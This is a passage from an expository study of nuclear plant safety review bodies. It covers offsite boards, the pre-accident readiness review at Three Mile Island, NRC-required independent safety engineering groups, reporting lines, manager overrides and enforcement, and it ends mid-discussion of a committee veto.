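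On the first day, the engineering subcommittee reads the controller evaluation and questions the design engineer. It agrees that the software is different, but asks whether the two controllers share a power supply, and learns that they do not. The operations subcommittee spends the morning in the control room and watches a shift handover. An operator explains that the two controllers display their alarms differently, which takes some getting used to.

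The maintenance subcommittee tours the pump rooms and then interviews technicians without their manager. One technician says that the training course for the second type of controller has been postponed twice because of the refuelling shutdown. The manager had presented training as on schedule, which was true of the department as a whole.

The subcommittees compare findings at a private meeting on the second evening. The engineers solved the common software fault, but they doubled the number of systems people have to understand. Only one of four maintenance crews can repair the second controller, and the operators have not practised with its alarms. The onsite committee's minutes discuss the software well but don't mention training.

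At the closing meeting, the chair presents this finding to the site vice president and the chief nuclear officer. The members recommend that the plant finish the training before the next pump test, and that the onsite committee ask about training whenever it reviews an equipment change. They do not recommend removing the controllers. The chair then sends a written report, and the board checks the plant's response at its next visit.

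Constellation's rules would have required the company to keep minutes of this meeting, including the board's decisions and recommendations, and to send them promptly to the managers responsible for the areas concerned. The minutes were also supposed to list the documents the board had read, which would help someone find out later whether a board had missed a warning or had never received it.

The weakness of such a visit is that the plant prepares most of it. The managers choose the presenters, write the summaries and know which rooms the members will tour. A board can rely less on them by choosing its own interviewees, asking for original records, changing its route at short notice and talking to people outside the company.

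The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee reviews safety at Diablo Canyon, a California plant owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). It is not an offsite board, because state officials choose its members, but its visits serve a similar purpose. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes three days of meetings in March 2023 by one committee member and two consultants. They met the site vice president, considered the critique of an emergency exercise held the previous September, and discussed long-range equipment plans. They also met the NRC's senior resident inspector, who could tell them about the plant without going through its managers.

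### Whether the rules required outside members

Constellation's rules limited how many board members could come from the plant but did not reserve a seat for anyone from outside the company. They recommended using consultants "as determined by the NSRB Chairperson", but a consultant who gives expert advice on one question has a smaller role than a member, who takes part in the board's decisions.

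Under the rule for the two-yearly review of the quality assurance program, the board members who carried out the review could be company employees, people from outside organisations, or both. The company evidently expected to have outside members, but it would have complied without them.

Constellation required the fire protection audit to use a qualified fire protection consultant from outside. But it left the chair to decide whether anyone from outside should review the company's safety as a whole.

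Constellation's text shows that a company could have an NRC-accepted program in which outside membership was voluntary. The rules required independence from the plant, which a company can achieve by appointing its head-office staff to the board. The text doesn't show what every other licence required, and some companies may have written stricter rules for themselves.

Companies had other reasons to invite outsiders. INPO's performance objectives include one on independent oversight at the corporate level, and a company that neglects it can expect criticism from its peers. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a 2016 bulletin from the industry's trade association, treated that objective as the right measure of how much board activity a company needs once the licence no longer requires it. The institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*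 offered companies a method for providing the "optimum level of outside perspective". Each company works out that level for itself, though the industry expects every company to have some outside perspective.

### The Palisades board

Palisades, a single-reactor plant, shut down in 2022. Holtec acquired it to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. Holtec describes the plant's Nuclear Safety Review Board as a mix of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the operating organisation. Its page lists three members, and none of their biographies mentions a job at Holtec. Constellation required at least five members, so either Palisades follows a different rule or Holtec has not listed the internal members.

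Michael Rencheck, the chair, was president and chief executive of Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, from August 2016 to June 2024, and then its executive vice chairman until June 2026. Before Bruce Power, he held senior positions at AREVA, a French supplier of nuclear equipment and fuel, and ran its North American subsidiary.

Edward Callan spent much of his career with Exelon and its successor Constellation. Between 2000 and 2009 he directed engineering, maintenance and operations at Limerick and was also plant manager. He later oversaw refuelling and maintenance shutdowns for the company's plants, served as its vice president of nuclear oversight, and ran Three Mile Island from 2015 to 2019. From 2022 to 2025 he chaired the maintenance subcommittee for the Tennessee Valley Authority's board.

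Joel Gebbie retired in July 2022 as chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power, which owns another nuclear plant in Michigan. He now has a consulting firm that advises nuclear companies and mentors their executives. He has worked with offsite boards and sits on the National Accrediting Board for Nuclear Training, which decides whether to accredit plants' training programs.

### What former executives know and what they share

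People who have run nuclear plants know things that are hard to learn from the outside. Callan has managed shutdowns when each day of delay was expensive, so he has probably heard most of the reasons people give for postponing a repair. Gebbie has been the kind of executive these boards advise. Members like them can tell a manager that a maintenance backlog is unusually large and name plants that reduced theirs.

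Other outsiders have some of this knowledge. NRC resident inspectors may know a particular plant better than any board member, but most have never run one, and their authority covers only compliance with NRC rules. INPO's teams have current operating experience, but they leave after an evaluation, and managers who want a good score have a reason to present the plant at its best. A board member returns to the same plant, remembers what its managers promised last time, and does not score or fine it, so managers may speak more openly.

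Experience is especially valuable for the Palisades restart because very few people have helped bring a closed American reactor back into service. Callan supports the startup review boards at the Crane Clean Energy Center, the new name for the reactor he once ran at Three Mile Island, and was its interim vice president in 2025. Gebbie has provided independent oversight of an effort to return a decommissioning plant to operation, though Holtec does not say which one. If a valve at one site has corroded during years of disuse, someone who works with both sites can ask about the same valve at the other.

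These overlapping jobs are also the main reason to doubt the members' independence. Retired chief nuclear officers and plant vice presidents are a small group who have worked for the same companies, advised one another's successors and often sat on the same industry bodies. Gebbie, for example, chaired an advisory council of the Nuclear Energy Institute and the board of the Utilities Service Alliance. Every chief nuclear officer is a possible client, and a consultant known for being difficult may receive fewer invitations from other operators.

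This does not show that any of the three is reluctant to criticise. A retired executive may not need the fees, and a reviewer who misses a serious problem also loses credibility. The incentives still favour criticising a plant for falling behind the rest of the industry, which is safe because the other operators will agree. It is harder to say that the whole industry is wrong about something, particularly for a person who followed the same practice for thirty years.

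Better pay arrangements or fixed terms would not remove shared assumptions, because even an honest member may not notice them. To counter them, a company would have to recruit someone with a different background, such as an airline safety manager, a researcher on human error or a former NRC inspector. That person would need time to learn how the plant works and would ask some questions with obvious answers, but this is a minor drawback on a board where several others have run reactors. The case for having former nuclear executives on a board is strong, but it does not justify giving them every outside seat.

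Rencheck brings some variety to Palisades, since Bruce Power has a different regulator and type of reactor, but all three named members come from the senior management of nuclear companies.

### Appointment, pay and terms

At Constellation, the chief nuclear officer, who was also the chief operations officer, appointed the board's chair, and the chair chose the other members. The executive responsible for running the plants therefore chose the person who would lead the review of them. This arrangement lets an executive pick a chair whose advice he or she will take seriously, but it also lets a defensive executive pick one who is unlikely to challenge him or her.

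The rules did not cover how long members served, how they could be removed or what they were paid. A fixed term can protect a reviewer, because the company has to wait for it to end or explain an early dismissal. It also brings in new people before the old ones grow too used to the plant. Without a fixed term, the company can keep a friendly member for decades and stop inviting a difficult one after a single visit. Holtec does not give its members' terms or fees, or say who appointed them.

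According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the Diablo Canyon committee's three members serve three-year terms. California's governor, attorney general and energy commission chair each appoint one member, so PG&E cannot replace a member whose report it dislikes.

The California Public Utilities Commission also publishes the members' pay. In 2025 they received an annual retainer of $10,800, plus $270 an hour for committee meetings and for other committee work beyond 40 hours a year. A member who spent 60 hours in meetings and 100 hours on other work would earn $43,200, plus expenses. The commission originally set the pay to match what PG&E paid for comparable services, and has revised it several times since. The figures may give a rough idea of what outside reviewers cost a nuclear company, though they are not an offsite board's fees.

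The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee also makes its findings public. Its *Thirty-Second Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2022) went to the NRC, the governor, the legislature, PG&E and local libraries. State law requires PG&E to respond, and the committee prints the response in its next report. Constellation's board, by contrast, sent its minutes to the company's own managers, so an outside member whose recommendation they ignored would have had to persuade the same managers again at the next meeting.

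## Three Mile Island and the full-time safety engineers it led to

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost so much cooling water that part of its core melted. The accident began in the condensate polishing system, which purifies water on its way back to the steam generators. Workers were trying to clear a blockage there when the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve on its cooling system opened and then failed to close. The operators did not realise that water was escaping through the valve, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that was replacing it.

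Metropolitan Edison ran the plant and belonged to a group of electricity companies called General Public Utilities (GPU). Five months before the accident, GPU had to decide whether the new reactor was ready to move from testing to commercial operation. It convened a separate board of senior managers for this decision instead of leaving it to the plant's standing review committees.

### The readiness review of October 1978

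The board met for a full day on 26 October 1978, after its members received a bound volume of material. According to GPU's *Report of Review Board for the Determination of Technical and Organizational Readiness* (1978), they had to judge whether the reactor was suitable for "safe, efficient, economic and legal commercial operation" and whether the companies were organised to support it.

Four of the seven members worked for GPU's service company, which supplied engineering and project management to the group. The other three came from GPU's three operating companies. J. G. Herbein, the Metropolitan Edison member, was the vice president in charge of that company's power stations, so a line manager helped decide whether the plant was ready. All 30 people on the attendance list, including the members, worked for GPU companies.

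The board went through seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the board heard | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 211 people assigned to the reactor and about 50 in support; all operator licences obtained | A reorganisation of the station |
| Procedures | Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures written, reviewed and verified | Nothing listed |
| Licences and permits | All in force, with one exception | Nine pressure vessels without permits; a safety valve on order since May |
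| Safety and security | Results of inspections, some carried out with insurers; 34 of 167 workplace safety items corrected | Fire protection for a cable room; a security system due in February 1979 |
| Construction | More than 10,000 deficiencies found, about 1,200 of them outstanding | About 850 that needed work and a quality control signature |
| Testing | Tests completed up to 75 percent of full power | The remaining tests; whether full reactor power could overload the turbine generator |
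| Power transmission and supply | Technical criteria met | Cost information, which Metropolitan Edison supplied later |

The report concluded that the reactor's status was acceptable on every criterion and that the operating company was prepared to run it commercially at 880 megawatts. Commercial operation began on 30 December.

The test program was incomplete on the day of the meeting, so the available evidence could not support all of that conclusion. The board left the final test results to a subcommittee of four of its seven members, including Herbein. A subcommittee is a sensible way to deal with a few late documents, but it was a weaker arrangement for the full-power tests because the other three members would depend on its interpretation of the results.

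The signature page had one column for members who concurred and another for those who dissented. This was useful because each member had to take a position personally, and anyone who disagreed had an obvious place to record it. But the columns did not establish what effect a dissent would have, such as delaying the start or sending the question to GPU's president. The report's discussion section contains no argument against starting.

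Some of the board's questions were good. The members realised that the new security system needed a fire safety review, and that people might need a way through it in an emergency. They asked about vibrating pipes in the emergency steam and feedwater systems, and recommended that the station consider checking the supports over the long term. They also learned that one test of the reactor's boron level had not agreed well with the prediction by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the reactor's manufacturer, and that B&W had resolved the mismatch by recalculating its prediction. The recalculation may well have been right, but the report does not explain what was wrong with the first calculation.

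The board also discussed at length the condensate polishing system, where the accident would begin, and the system that supplies make-up water to the plant, but the resulting assignments concerned only the make-up system. Herbein and the station superintendent, G. P. Miller, had to define its remaining problems and propose a date for fixing them, and the station's staff had to make sure that the idle equipment did not deteriorate. The board was worried about an unplanned shutdown, and lost output is the only danger that GPU's report mentions in its account of the discussion. It would be unfair to expect the seven managers to have foreseen the accident, which also required a stuck valve and a misunderstanding in the control room.

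The review of procedures was very brief. The report lists the categories of procedure and mentions a comparison of the number in each. Counting procedures can show that a category is missing, but not whether an operator facing contradictory instruments could find and follow the right procedure.

None of the seven criteria covered events at similar reactors. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a B&W reactor, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not seriously damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the incident had foreshadowed the later accident. It concluded that in several important cases GPU, Metropolitan Edison and B&W had failed to obtain enough information about safety problems, to analyse it adequately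 or to act on it. It found a similar problem at the NRC.

A board that meets for one day can do little about the first two of these failures. Its members could have discussed the Davis-Besse incident only if someone had taken the time to read about it, understand that it could happen at Three Mile Island, and put it in the bound volume.

### From a general upgrade to a group of engineers

The investigations that followed the accident produced many recommendations, some of them incompatible. NRC's draft *Criteria for Utility Management and Technical Competence* (February 1980) observed that the investigations still agreed on the need for a general improvement in the people and organisations running nuclear plants. The draft proposed that every company owning a plant should have an organisation, partly on site, to carry out independent reviews and audits and to give the plant technical support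 with maintenance, modifications and operating problems.

Those two jobs conflict, because an engineer who has helped design a repair is a poor choice to review it independently. In its later guidance, the NRC kept most of the list of subjects but dropped the duty to provide technical support. This did not fully separate the two jobs, because the reviewers were still supposed to help establish requirements for the plant's programs.

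The draft also described another new full-time post, the shift technical advisor, who could reach the control room within minutes and advise the shift supervisor on how the reactor was behaving. The advisor would not work the controls or command the operators. The advisor was meant to help during an event like the one at Three Mile Island, while the reviewers were meant to make such an event less likely through work over months or years.

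The NRC published its action plan in May 1980 and clarified it that November in NUREG-0737. The Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG) originated in item I.B.1.2 of these documents. According to NRC's *Task I.B*, the aim was to give each company a full-time safety engineering staff on site and a systematic program for reviewing operating experience.

Under NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981), which told the agency's staff how to judge applications for operating licences, a group needed at least five engineers with no other duties. They had to work at the plant but report to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company, outside the chain of command for power production. Each engineer needed a bachelor's degree in engineering and two to four years' experience in the field, at least one of them in nuclear work. At least once a month, the group had to send management a summary of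 its activities, with advice on the overall quality and safety of operations.

A company with several sites could ask to do part of the work centrally. It would still need a group at each plant, though perhaps a slightly smaller one. The NRC also said that the group's work was separate from the reviews by the onsite committee and the offsite board, so a company could not satisfy the requirement by renaming either body.

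### The Seabrook specification

The future operator of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire drafted technical specifications for its independent safety engineering group while the plant was still under construction. The draft, *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)* (1982), is less than a page long. The company had to answer questions from NRC licensing staff about the group's charter. *Responds to open items re independent safety engineering group charter*, an entry in the agency's document library, records that the company sent revised wording.

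Seabrook's group had to examine how the plant was operating, along with NRC publications, industry advisories and licensees' event reports, for possible ways to improve safety. A report on a stuck valve in Ohio is the kind of material it would have examined. The group also had to review the plant's activities to verify independently that people were performing them correctly and that human errors were as few as practical.

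In a nuclear plant, "verification" often means that a second person checks a job and signs for it before work continues. To avoid misunderstanding, a footnote in the Seabrook text states that the group was "not responsible for sign-off function". Its engineers could watch a valve repair and report that the mechanics had used the wrong torque, but the repair did not need their signature.

When the engineers found something to improve, they had to make detailed recommendations to the Nuclear Services Manager. These could cover procedures, equipment, maintenance, operations or anything else that affected safety. A detailed proposal, such as replacing a particular seal on four named valves before the next shutdown, is harder to ignore than general advice to improve maintenance, which a manager can easily agree with and then not act on.

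The group was well suited to address the first two failures that the President's Commission had identified, because it would collect and analyse information about safety problems. Managers still decided whether to act on the analysis, and the Seabrook text did not require the Nuclear Services Manager to accept a recommendation, answer it by a certain date or explain a refusal.

### Why the group had no power to approve

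The ISEG's lack of a sign-off would be a weakness in a dispute. An onsite committee has to make a recommendation before the plant manager approves certain changes, but nothing had to wait for the ISEG. A plant could install a modification while the group was still writing up its concerns.

Approval work can easily fill a reviewer's week. FitzPatrick's operator cited this problem when it asked to delegate much of its onsite committee's procedure review. If five engineers had to sign every work package, they would receive packages daily, each with a deadline. Event reports from other plants would have no deadline, so the engineers would probably read them last.

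Reviewers who approve a change are partly responsible for it, so they have a reason to defend their decision if the change later causes trouble. An ISEG engineer could investigate without having an earlier approval to defend. The plant's staff might also speak more freely to an engineer who could not stop their work, though they would know that the engineer's findings went to management.

On balance, the NRC's choice was sensible, because the group was mainly meant to look for problems that nobody had put on an agenda, and the plants already had an onsite committee to examine proposals. But the group needed a guarantee that somebody would answer its recommendations, and the Seabrook text did not include one.

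In March 1982, the NRC's Region V office, which covered the western states, noticed that the agency's standard wording for technical specifications required the onsite and offsite review bodies to document and report their work but did not require the same of the ISEG. NRC's *Proposed Change to Section 6.2.3 of Standard Technical Specifications* agreed and suggested a new paragraph on records. Seabrook's November 1982 text has no such paragraph. The monthly summary of activities in the NRC's review plan partly filled the gap, but without a list of recommendations and their outcomes, an inspector would have difficulty telling whether managers had ignored the group's advice or the group had offered none.

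### Full-time engineers compared with a part-time board

The most obvious difference between the full-time engineers and an offsite board is how much time they have for reviews. If five engineers each work 1,800 hours a year, they have 9,000 hours. Suppose a five-member offsite board makes two three-day visits a year, and each member spends two days reading before each visit. At eight hours a day, the board has 400 hours. The engineers have more than twenty times as much, and they can review an event when it happens instead of waiting for the next meeting.

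Full-time safety engineers also have better access than board members. Even a determined board member has only a few days to look beyond the plant's presentations. An engineer with a desk at the plant can attend the morning meeting, walk to the pump room after lunch and return at night when a different crew is on duty. Because the engineer is there all year, managers cannot keep up a good impression the whole time.

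In the earlier example of the two cooling pumps, the offsite board learned of the postponed training only when it visited, four months after the plant replaced the controllers. An ISEG engineer might have heard about it the week it happened. The engineer might also have read about a software fault at another plant while the design was still on paper, and told the design engineer long before the package reached the onsite committee. The problem would have been easier to fix then, since nobody had yet bought the controllers or promised a date.

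However, people who work at one plant for years get used to its faults. If a pump always leaks a little, they come to see the leak as normal, and an engineer who has reported it twice may not do so again. A board member who comes every six months is more likely to find the leak strange, and may know that other plants do not tolerate it.

The two kinds of reviewer also differ in experience and seniority. The engineers know the plant's equipment and the shortcuts its staff take, but the minimum qualifications did not require any of them to have run a department or managed a refuelling shutdown. A retired chief nuclear officer on the board can criticise a plan to the company's executives as a former equal. An engineer with three years' experience would need considerable courage and strong support from their managers to do the same.

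Neither arrangement is clearly more independent. The NRC wanted the group to report outside the chain of command for power production. By that measure, it was further from production pressure than Constellation's offsite board, whose chair was appointed by the executive in charge of all the company's plants. But the engineers depended on the company for their whole salary, and their next promotion might be into a department they had criticised. Outside board members have other work or a pension, although some also hope for business from nuclear companies.

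A company would benefit from having both full-time safety engineers and an offsite board. The engineers could give the board evidence that did not come from line managers, and the board could ask the executives what had happened to the engineers' recommendations. The Seabrook text, however, sent the engineers' recommendations to one manager and did not mention the offsite board.

### Which plants had to have a group

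The NRC introduced the requirement through its reviews of companies applying for new operating licences. Between January and July 1980, it evaluated the organisation and management of six such applicants: Sequoyah, North Anna 2, Salem 2, Diablo Canyon, McGuire and Farley 2. It later evaluated Zion, Indian Point and the undamaged first reactor at Three Mile Island. These reviews covered management as a whole, so they do not prove that a given plant had an ISEG. From 1981, the *Standard Review Plan* listed an ISEG among the criteria for applicants. Plants that already had licences did not go through this process, so many of the reactors running at the time of the accident had no equivalent obligation.

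The NRC considered a wider upgrade of management and staffing that would have applied to running plants as well as new ones. Consultants at Pacific Northwest Laboratory estimated that better management could reduce human errors by 20 percent at the worst quarter of plants, by 10 percent at the middle half, and not at all at the best quarter. The average reduction of 10 percent would lower the expected frequency of a core melt at one reactor, Oconee 3, by five in a million per year.

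The consultants calculated that the upgrade would reduce the public's total radiation dose by 50,400 man-rem across 142 reactors with about 26 years of operation left. It would cost industry and the NRC about $66 million, or roughly $1,300 for each man-rem avoided. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent, which was a judgement by experienced people. The NRC acknowledged the uncertainty and gave the upgrade a medium priority.

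The NRC then dropped most of the work. In 1984 the industry set up its own committee on management and staffing, and by 1986 the NRC was moving away from detailed rules about how companies should organise themselves and towards judging their performance. In January 1987 it closed the main items with no new requirements. The ISEG therefore remained a feature of newer plants and never became a general requirement.

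The consultants' estimate was for the whole management upgrade, so it is little help in judging the value of five safety engineers. The NRC's history of item I.B.1.2 names the companies the agency reviewed, but gives no figures on how many recommendations their groups made, how many the plants adopted or whether errors became less frequent. Plants required to have a group could in principle have been compared with the others, but the results would have been hard to interpret because the plants with groups were also newer and had different designs and less experienced staff.

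### How the groups lost their place

South Texas had an ISEG in its technical specifications. In *Application for amends to licenses NPF-76 & NPF-80*, the plant's operator asked to remove the reference to the group and move all the details of its functions to the plant's safety analysis report. The application is older than its catalogue entry, which the NRC released in 2020. In 1995, the NRC gave licensees general permission to relocate such rules.

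Moving the group's description to the safety analysis report did not abolish the group or require any immediate change in the engineers' work. But the company could revise much of that report without a licence amendment, so it could then much more easily reduce the group from five engineers to three or give its work to another department.

Many companies eventually dissolved their groups or merged them into quality assurance. The design of the groups probably made this tempting. Five engineers were a permanent expense, and because work did not require their signatures, it continued when a post was empty. Their duties also overlapped with those of quality assurance auditors, who checked whether staff were doing work correctly, and of INPO, which sent the plants lessons from events elsewhere. A manager looking for savings could reasonably argue that the company was paying for the same review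 twice. The group's best results would have been preventing accidents, and the value of that is difficult to compare with the cost of five salaries.

A merger could even help the engineers follow up on problems, because quality assurance departments have formal ways to record a deficiency and track it until someone corrects it. The Seabrook group's rules lacked these. But a merger also risks making the engineers work like auditors, checking the plant against written requirements on a fixed schedule. A plant with the same type of relief valve as Davis-Besse could have passed every such audit in 1978, because the written requirements did not yet include the lesson from Davis-Besse.

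## Reporting lines and disagreements between reviewers and managers

A plant manager needs the onsite committee's recommendation before approving certain changes, but does not have to follow it. The manager may accept the advice, ask the engineers for a better proposal or approve the change despite the committee's objections.

### Advice and decisions

Under wording the NRC approved, Limerick's committee had "to advise the Plant Manager on all matters related to nuclear safety". The same phrase appears in the NRC's 1992 page for South Texas and in Peach Bottom's early rules in NRC files, except that Peach Bottom's committee advised the station superintendent.

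The specification that the New York Power Authority proposed for FitzPatrick in 1994 had the committee "recommend" that the resident manager approve or disapprove a proposal, but "render determinations" on whether the proposal involved an unreviewed safety question and so needed the NRC's permission. "Render determinations" sounds more final, which makes some sense, since a manager's opinion of a modification cannot change what 10 CFR 50.59 requires. But the specification also let the resident manager resolve any disagreement with the committee, and made no exception for these determinations. The manager could therefore overrule the committee on a legal question, at the risk that the NRC would later agree with the committee.

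Offsite boards are advisory too. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's offsite board advised the chief nuclear officer, who also oversaw its activities. FitzPatrick's offsite committee reported to the executive vice president for nuclear generation, who approved its charter.

### Where the minutes and reports go

Reviewers with no authority to make decisions depend on the right people reading their reports. At FitzPatrick, the onsite committee's report on a violation of the technical specifications went first to the resident manager, who had to forward it to the executive vice president and the chair of the offsite committee. The specifications set no deadline for forwarding it.

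Constellation's onsite committee had to send such reports to the plant general manager, the site vice president, the chief nuclear officer and the offsite board's chair. This arrangement is better because the plant general manager had less opportunity to ask for softer wording before the executives saw the report.

| Document | FitzPatrick, proposed 1994 | Constellation, about 2013 |
|---|---|---|
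| Onsite committee's minutes | To the executive vice president and offsite chair; no deadline | To the plant general manager, site vice president and offsite chair; no deadline |
| Report on a violation of the technical specifications | To the resident manager, who forwards it to the executive vice president and offsite chair; no deadline | To the plant general manager, site vice president, chief nuclear officer and offsite chair; no deadline |
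| Notice that the plant manager and the committee disagree | To the executive vice president and offsite chair within 24 hours, and in writing by the next business day | To the site vice president and offsite chair, in writing within 24 hours |

The most serious events had to be reported faster. If FitzPatrick exceeded a safety limit, the resident manager had to report it to the NRC immediately, and the executive vice president and the offsite chair had to be told within 24 hours. The committee then carried out a full investigation, and the resident manager forwarded its findings to the executive vice president, the offsite chair and the NRC.

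Minutes take longer, and both companies and the NRC have paid attention to how long they may take. The NRC's *Amend to application for OL revising Tech Spec Sections 6.5.2 & 6.2.3* (2020), a catalogue entry for an older document, records that one applicant for an operating licence proposed that its safety review committee approve its minutes within six weeks of a meeting. Another entry, *Forwards revised Tech Spec pages* (2018), records that a company revised its rules on the quorum and the timeliness of minutes at the NRC's request.

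The delay matters more if the minutes also carry other documents. The NRC amended four licences so that the offsite board could use its minutes to forward certain reports, according to a catalogue entry that the agency released in 2024, when it also released entries for older documents. This saves the board from writing the same thing twice, but if a board has six weeks to approve its minutes, an executive who relies on them might not read a report until six weeks after the meeting.

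Constellation had to keep the minutes of both review bodies for the lifetime of the plant, although it could discard records of changes to required procedures after five years. An investigator could therefore find out whether a committee had warned the plant manager about the cause of an accident ten or twenty years before it happened.

### When the plant manager overrides the committee

The notice of disagreement in the table's last row was the committee's main protection against a manager who ignored it. FitzPatrick's existing specification had the same time limits but did not make clear who had to send the notice. The 1994 proposal gave this duty to the committee, which was sensible because a manager who has just overruled the committee has little reason to tell the executives quickly.

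Suppose the plant manager in the earlier example of the two cooling pumps rejects the committee's advice. On Thursday afternoon, the committee votes against installing the identical digital controllers and finds that they need NRC approval, because one software fault could stop both pumps. The refuelling shutdown has twelve days left. At 10 a.m. on Friday, the manager decides that such a fault is too unlikely to matter and approves the installation.

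Under FitzPatrick's clause, the committee must notify the executive vice president and the offsite chair by 10 a.m. on Saturday and follow up in writing on Monday. Under Constellation's, the site vice president and the offsite chair must receive written notice by the same Saturday deadline. Neither clause requires the plant manager to wait, so technicians could start replacing the controllers on Friday afternoon and finish before anyone senior has read the committee's reasons.

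The clause does not require any response to the notice, so the executive vice president can order the work to stop only under ordinary executive authority over the plant. The offsite chair cannot order a stop but can advise the executive, call an early board meeting or, under Constellation's rules, ask the onsite committee for a special investigation.

If the executive supports the manager, the change may still need a licence amendment under 10 CFR 50.59. If the committee is right that it does, the company will be running the plant with an unapproved change, and its own minutes will record the committee's objection. An NRC inspector who reads them will already have much of the evidence for a violation. That risk may deter a plant manager more than a call from the executive vice president.

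The clause applies only if the committee as a body disagrees with the manager. A manager who expects to lose the vote can avoid a reportable disagreement by withdrawing the proposal or talking to members individually beforehand. The clause also doesn't cover a member who is outvoted. Robison, in *Commentary On Dissent About Nuclear Safety*, discusses a teaching case in which Alison doubts her plant committee's justification for continuing to operate. The committee has not determined what would happen if the plant had only one working heat exchanger. Robison argues that Alison should speak up because, if the safety criteria require the plant to assume the loss of a heat exchanger, the committee is failing in one of its obligations. Under FitzPatrick's clause, though, her objection would not have to go beyond the meeting if her colleagues disagreed with her. GPU's 1978 readiness board, by contrast,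 gave dissenting members a column to sign.

At FitzPatrick, the offsite committee was also not entirely neutral. The New York Power Authority wanted to take the resident manager off the onsite committee but keep the manager as a voting member of the offsite one, and argued that this would avoid a conflict of interest. The change would have removed one conflict, because the manager would no longer have chaired a committee whose work he or she helped to review. But the manager could still have voted on the offsite committee's advice about an override that he or she had made.

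### Who should receive the advice

A plant manager can act on advice within minutes and usually understands the equipment involved. Constellation's plant general manager was responsible for operations and maintenance and had to ensure "safe, reliable, and efficient operation". The onsite committee therefore advised the person most directly responsible for the plant's output. This arrangement is reasonable for the many proposals on which safety and output do not conflict, but it works less well when the committee wants to delay a restart, because the manager has to explain the lost days.

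A chief nuclear officer answers for the output of all the company's reactors. If a company has four equal reactors, each at its own plant, a week's unplanned shutdown at one reduces the annual output its plant manager answers for by about 2 percent, but reduces the chief nuclear officer's total by only about half a percent. The chief nuclear officer can also compare the plants and send more money or staff to one that needs it. However, a board that reports to this officer is in a difficult position if the problem is the officer's own policy, such as a cut in maintenance staff at every plant. Constellation's chief nuclear officer was also its chief operations officer, so even at this level the same executive was responsible for both production and the response to the board's advice.

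The chief executive answers for the whole company's financial results, and the directors usually answer to its shareholders. One reactor's schedule matters less to them if the company has other businesses, and they can overrule or replace a chief nuclear officer who neglects safety. But most of them know much less about reactors than that officer does, and may not be able to tell a serious warning from a routine complaint. They also set or approve budgets, so they may accept a week's delay and still put off an expensive repair for years.

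Neither FitzPatrick's offsite committee nor Constellation's board reported to a chief executive or to company directors. However, if Constellation's quality assurance staff could not settle a dispute with another department at the plant, the dispute went to the company's head of quality assurance and the site vice president, then to the chief nuclear officer, and finally to the president and chief executive. The quality assurance organisation could also suspend unsatisfactory work. The onsite committee had neither of these powers, and the plant general manager settled disputes with it.

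That difference is hard to justify. The onsite committee should still advise the plant manager, because most of its work needs a quick answer from someone who knows the plant. An offsite board can reasonably advise the chief nuclear officer on most subjects, but it should also be able to go to the chief executive or the directors without that officer's permission. INPO already does this when a company fails to respond to its criticism. Plants can also change a written reporting line, as Davis-Besse did for its ISEG.

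### What the NRC can enforce

A company can ignore its review committee's advice without necessarily breaking any rule, but skipping a required review breaches its licence. A 1984 licence amendment for the first reactor at Nine Mile Point, in New York, includes the NRC's usual condition that the licensee "shall operate the facility in accordance with the Technical Specifications". If those specifications require a monthly meeting, a quorum of five or a review of every violation, the company breaches its licence by failing to meet that requirement.

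In November 1975, NRC inspectors spent five days inspecting the first reactor at Three Mile Island. The resulting *Notice of Violation* cited the company for two failures to review violations. Its corporate technical staff had not reviewed a violation of a technical specification, which the NRC classed as an "infraction". The onsite committee had not reviewed violations listed in two earlier NRC inspection reports, which was a "deficiency", the less serious grade. The NRC asked for nothing more about other failures that the company had found in its own audits, reported promptly, and begun to correct.

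An inspector can show that a committee skipped a review by comparing the list of violations with the committee's minutes. A poor decision made at a properly held meeting is harder to cite, because the specifications require the committee to review a proposal but cannot require it to reach the right conclusion. The inspector would have to argue that competent people should have seen the problem from the information available at the time, and the members could reply that they had discussed it and disagreed.

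NRC inspectors comment on the quality of a committee's work. After an automatic shutdown at a plant run by the Pennsylvania company PP&L, they wrote that the onsite committee "performed its function well". They could presumably have criticized the committee instead, but a criticism would not in itself be a violation. *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026), the NRC's current instructions to inspectors, also includes a formal category between a comment and a violation, which is a finding that does not involve a violation. An inspector could record a weak review as this kind of finding, but the NRC could not issue a notice of violation without a breach.

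More often, the NRC cites what went wrong in the plant. In one recent case, it found that a company had not given its workers adequate maintenance instructions for an emergency diesel generator, which left the generator unable to do its job. The agency based the finding on Appendix B's requirements for instructions. If an onsite committee had approved those instructions, the citation would not need to mention it. In March 2025, the NRC cited Arkansas Nuclear One because an operator had repeatedly visited non-work websites while on watch in the control room. This was also a breach of written procedures, and such breaches are much easier to prove than bad judgement.

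The NRC can also act if a company punishes a reviewer for disagreeing. In February 1994, the operator of Nine Mile Point dismissed a senior engineer from the Independent Safety Engineering Group at its second reactor. The engineer complained to the Department of Labor that this was retaliation for raising safety concerns with senior management. A district director at the department rejected the complaint, but the engineer appealed to an administrative law judge, who heard the case that December. After reading the judge's decision of 15 March 1995, the NRC staff considered the dismissal an apparent violation of 10 CFR 50.7, which protects employees who raise safety concerns, and began weighing enforcement action. By then, thirteen months had passed since the dismissal, which could already have discouraged other reviewers at the plant from raising concerns.

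### The argument over a veto

Some of these problems would disappear if the plant manager needed the committee's agreement to proceed. In the pump example, the old controllers would stay in place until the engineers had dealt with the common software fault. An unnecessary delay usually costs the company money, while a wrong approval could contribute to an accident, so there is a good case for letting the more cautious side prevail. Plants already accept that others can stop them, since the NRC can refuse a licence amendment and Constellation's quality assurance staff could suspend work.

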